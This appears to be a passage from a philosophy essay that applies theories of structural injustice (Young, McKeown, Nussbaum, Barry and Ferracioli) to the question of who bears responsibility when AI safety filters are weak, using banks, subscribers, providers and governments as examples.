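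The four parameters can conflict. The hospital has a strong interest and little power, while the ministry has enormous power and mixed interests, and Young gives no formula for weighing one parameter against another. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, replies that the parameters guide practical judgement and could never work like an algorithm. That is a fair reply for a person deciding where to volunteer, but it is less helpful when 100 banks have to agree on who pays for the audit.

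### Blame for doing nothing

Young thinks we shouldn't blame people for their part in a structural injustice. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that this makes the responsibility too weak. If someone ought to act and doesn't, then once the time for acting has passed, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Suppose a bank learns in 2027 that it could easily press for audits, and by 2032 it has done nothing. On Nussbaum's view, the bank has done something wrong, while on Young's it merely has the same responsibility it had in 2027.

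Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of contradiction. He compares her notion of responsibility to the word "tomorrow", which always refers to the future relative to when it is spoken. "Tomorrow is Sunday" can be true on Saturday and false on Sunday without contradiction.

Smyth thinks the real trouble is psychological. Young says that we may criticise people for doing too little but should not blame them for the injustice. Smyth answers that people who are being criticised can't tell criticism from blame. Homeowners who hear that they contribute to homelessness will feel guilty or ashamed, however tactfully someone puts it, and will start making excuses, such as that their own part is tiny or that fixing the problem is somebody else's job.

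Guljar draws the opposite lesson from the same reactions. He thinks campaigners do better to talk about what people can change, because guilt tends to make people defensive. He also argues that accountability can come from outside pressure. In his account, the campaign against sweatshops succeeded by exposing powerful companies and organising against them, without needing to make every shopper feel guilty.

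Smyth's objection is weaker against organisations than against individuals. A bank's staff may feel accused, but its board can still answer criticism by giving someone a budget and a deadline. Nussbaum's objection is stronger against organisations, because it is often clear what they could have done. It seems right to blame a bank for doing nothing for years when it knew how to help at little cost, though this would not make it guilty of every attack that a better filter might have stopped.

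### Whether liability can do the same work

Barry and Ferracioli think that Young separates the two kinds of responsibility too sharply. Young worries that blaming one party excuses the others. They reply, much as Kaiserman does in discussing the "pie fallacy", that one party's liability doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a clothing company's demand for low prices and fast delivery helps explain why a factory owner neglects safety, both the company and the owner have reason to put things right.

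They also reject Young's assumption that people are liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without them. In their example, Alice and Helen each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down Tony's house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither woman made a difference, but both are liable. Similarly, suppose two large buyers each press a provider to weaken a filter, and either could have succeeded alone. If the change is wrongful and harmful, neither buyer can excuse itself by arguing that the other's pressure would have been enough.

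Barry and Ferracioli add that someone can have a duty to help remedy an injustice without deserving punishment. They would require help from people who sustain unjust rules, could find out about better ones, and could act without great sacrifice. A big bank would probably meet all three conditions. An ordinary subscriber might not meet the second, because providers publish so little about their filters.

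They also think Young's focus on the future can be unfair. A country that wastes its money has less capacity to help exploited workers, so more prudent countries have to pay more. Similarly, a bank that buys AI but has neglected its security team could say it has little expertise to contribute and leave the work to more careful competitors. If past neglect never counts against buyers, each has an incentive to wait.

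In her defence, Young says that she doesn't want to replace liability and that both models look backwards and forwards to some extent. But she also says that blaming people only distantly connected to a harm is usually inappropriate. The criticism is therefore strongest for distant participants with a lot of influence, such as a retailer that sets prices for a whole supply chain.

According to *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024), Robert Goodin and Christian Barry argue that Young's reasons against holding people responsible for the past would also count against holding them responsible for the future. If a subscriber's contribution is too small and untraceable to justify blame, it is hard to see why it would justify a duty to campaign. The most likely answer is that a duty to help with reform burdens the subscriber much less than punishment would,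 so it needs a weaker justification.

### Buyers with room to manoeuvre

Maeve McKeown keeps much of Young's theory but thinks it neglects power. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024), she reconsiders Young's example of Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord has treated her especially badly. McKeown points out that landlords could charge less and governments could intervene. For instance, a programme in the South Bronx that gave tenants free legal help prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases.

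She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

| Kind | What defines it | What it would mean for weak AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or could foresee it, and nobody has the capacity to remedy it | Competition traps every company, buyer and government |
| Avoidable | People could foresee it, and someone powerful could remedy it but doesn't | Governments or large buyers could require better safeguards but don't |
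| Deliberate | Powerful agents keep it going because they benefit | A company fights disclosure rules so that it can go on selling a filter it knows is weak |

When AI companies say none of them can slow down alone, they are describing something close to "pure" structural injustice, which no one could foresee or prevent. But the companies publish reports on the risks, so the danger is foreseeable, and governments could restrict all of them at once. Where safeguards are too weak, the injustice is therefore best described as "avoidable". We would need evidence of motive to call it "deliberate".

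McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible if they could remedy an injustice and fail to, but Bulgan and Gentile report that she gives ordinary citizens only a political responsibility. On this view, a ministry would deserve blame for neglecting its part, but a subscriber would not. This answers much of Nussbaum's objection without treating millions of customers as guilty.

The bank's position is less clear. McKeown says power depends on the relationship, as when a teacher has power over students but has to satisfy parents and universities. A bank may be able to change its contract with one provider but not the pace at which several providers compete, and it would be to blame only for what it could have changed.

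McKeown's typology has critics too. Bulgan and Gentile report that Rossella De Bernardi doubts an injustice is still "structural" if identifiable people maintain it on purpose, and that Mara Marin worries McKeown relies too much on the powerful to bring about change. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown takes for granted what makes something an injustice. McKeown's definition requires that some social groups suffer oppression or domination, so her account, like Young's, has difficulty accounting for a danger that threatens everyone equally.

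David Owen, another critic whom Bulgan and Gentile discuss, argues that justice requires giving the people most affected a central role in decisions. Campaigners against sweatshops, for example, needed to listen to the workers, who could lose their jobs because of a boycott. The future victims of an AI-assisted attack can't take part in decisions, since nobody knows who they will be. Public health agencies and the security staff of small organisations could speak for them when large buyers and providers negotiate over safeguards.
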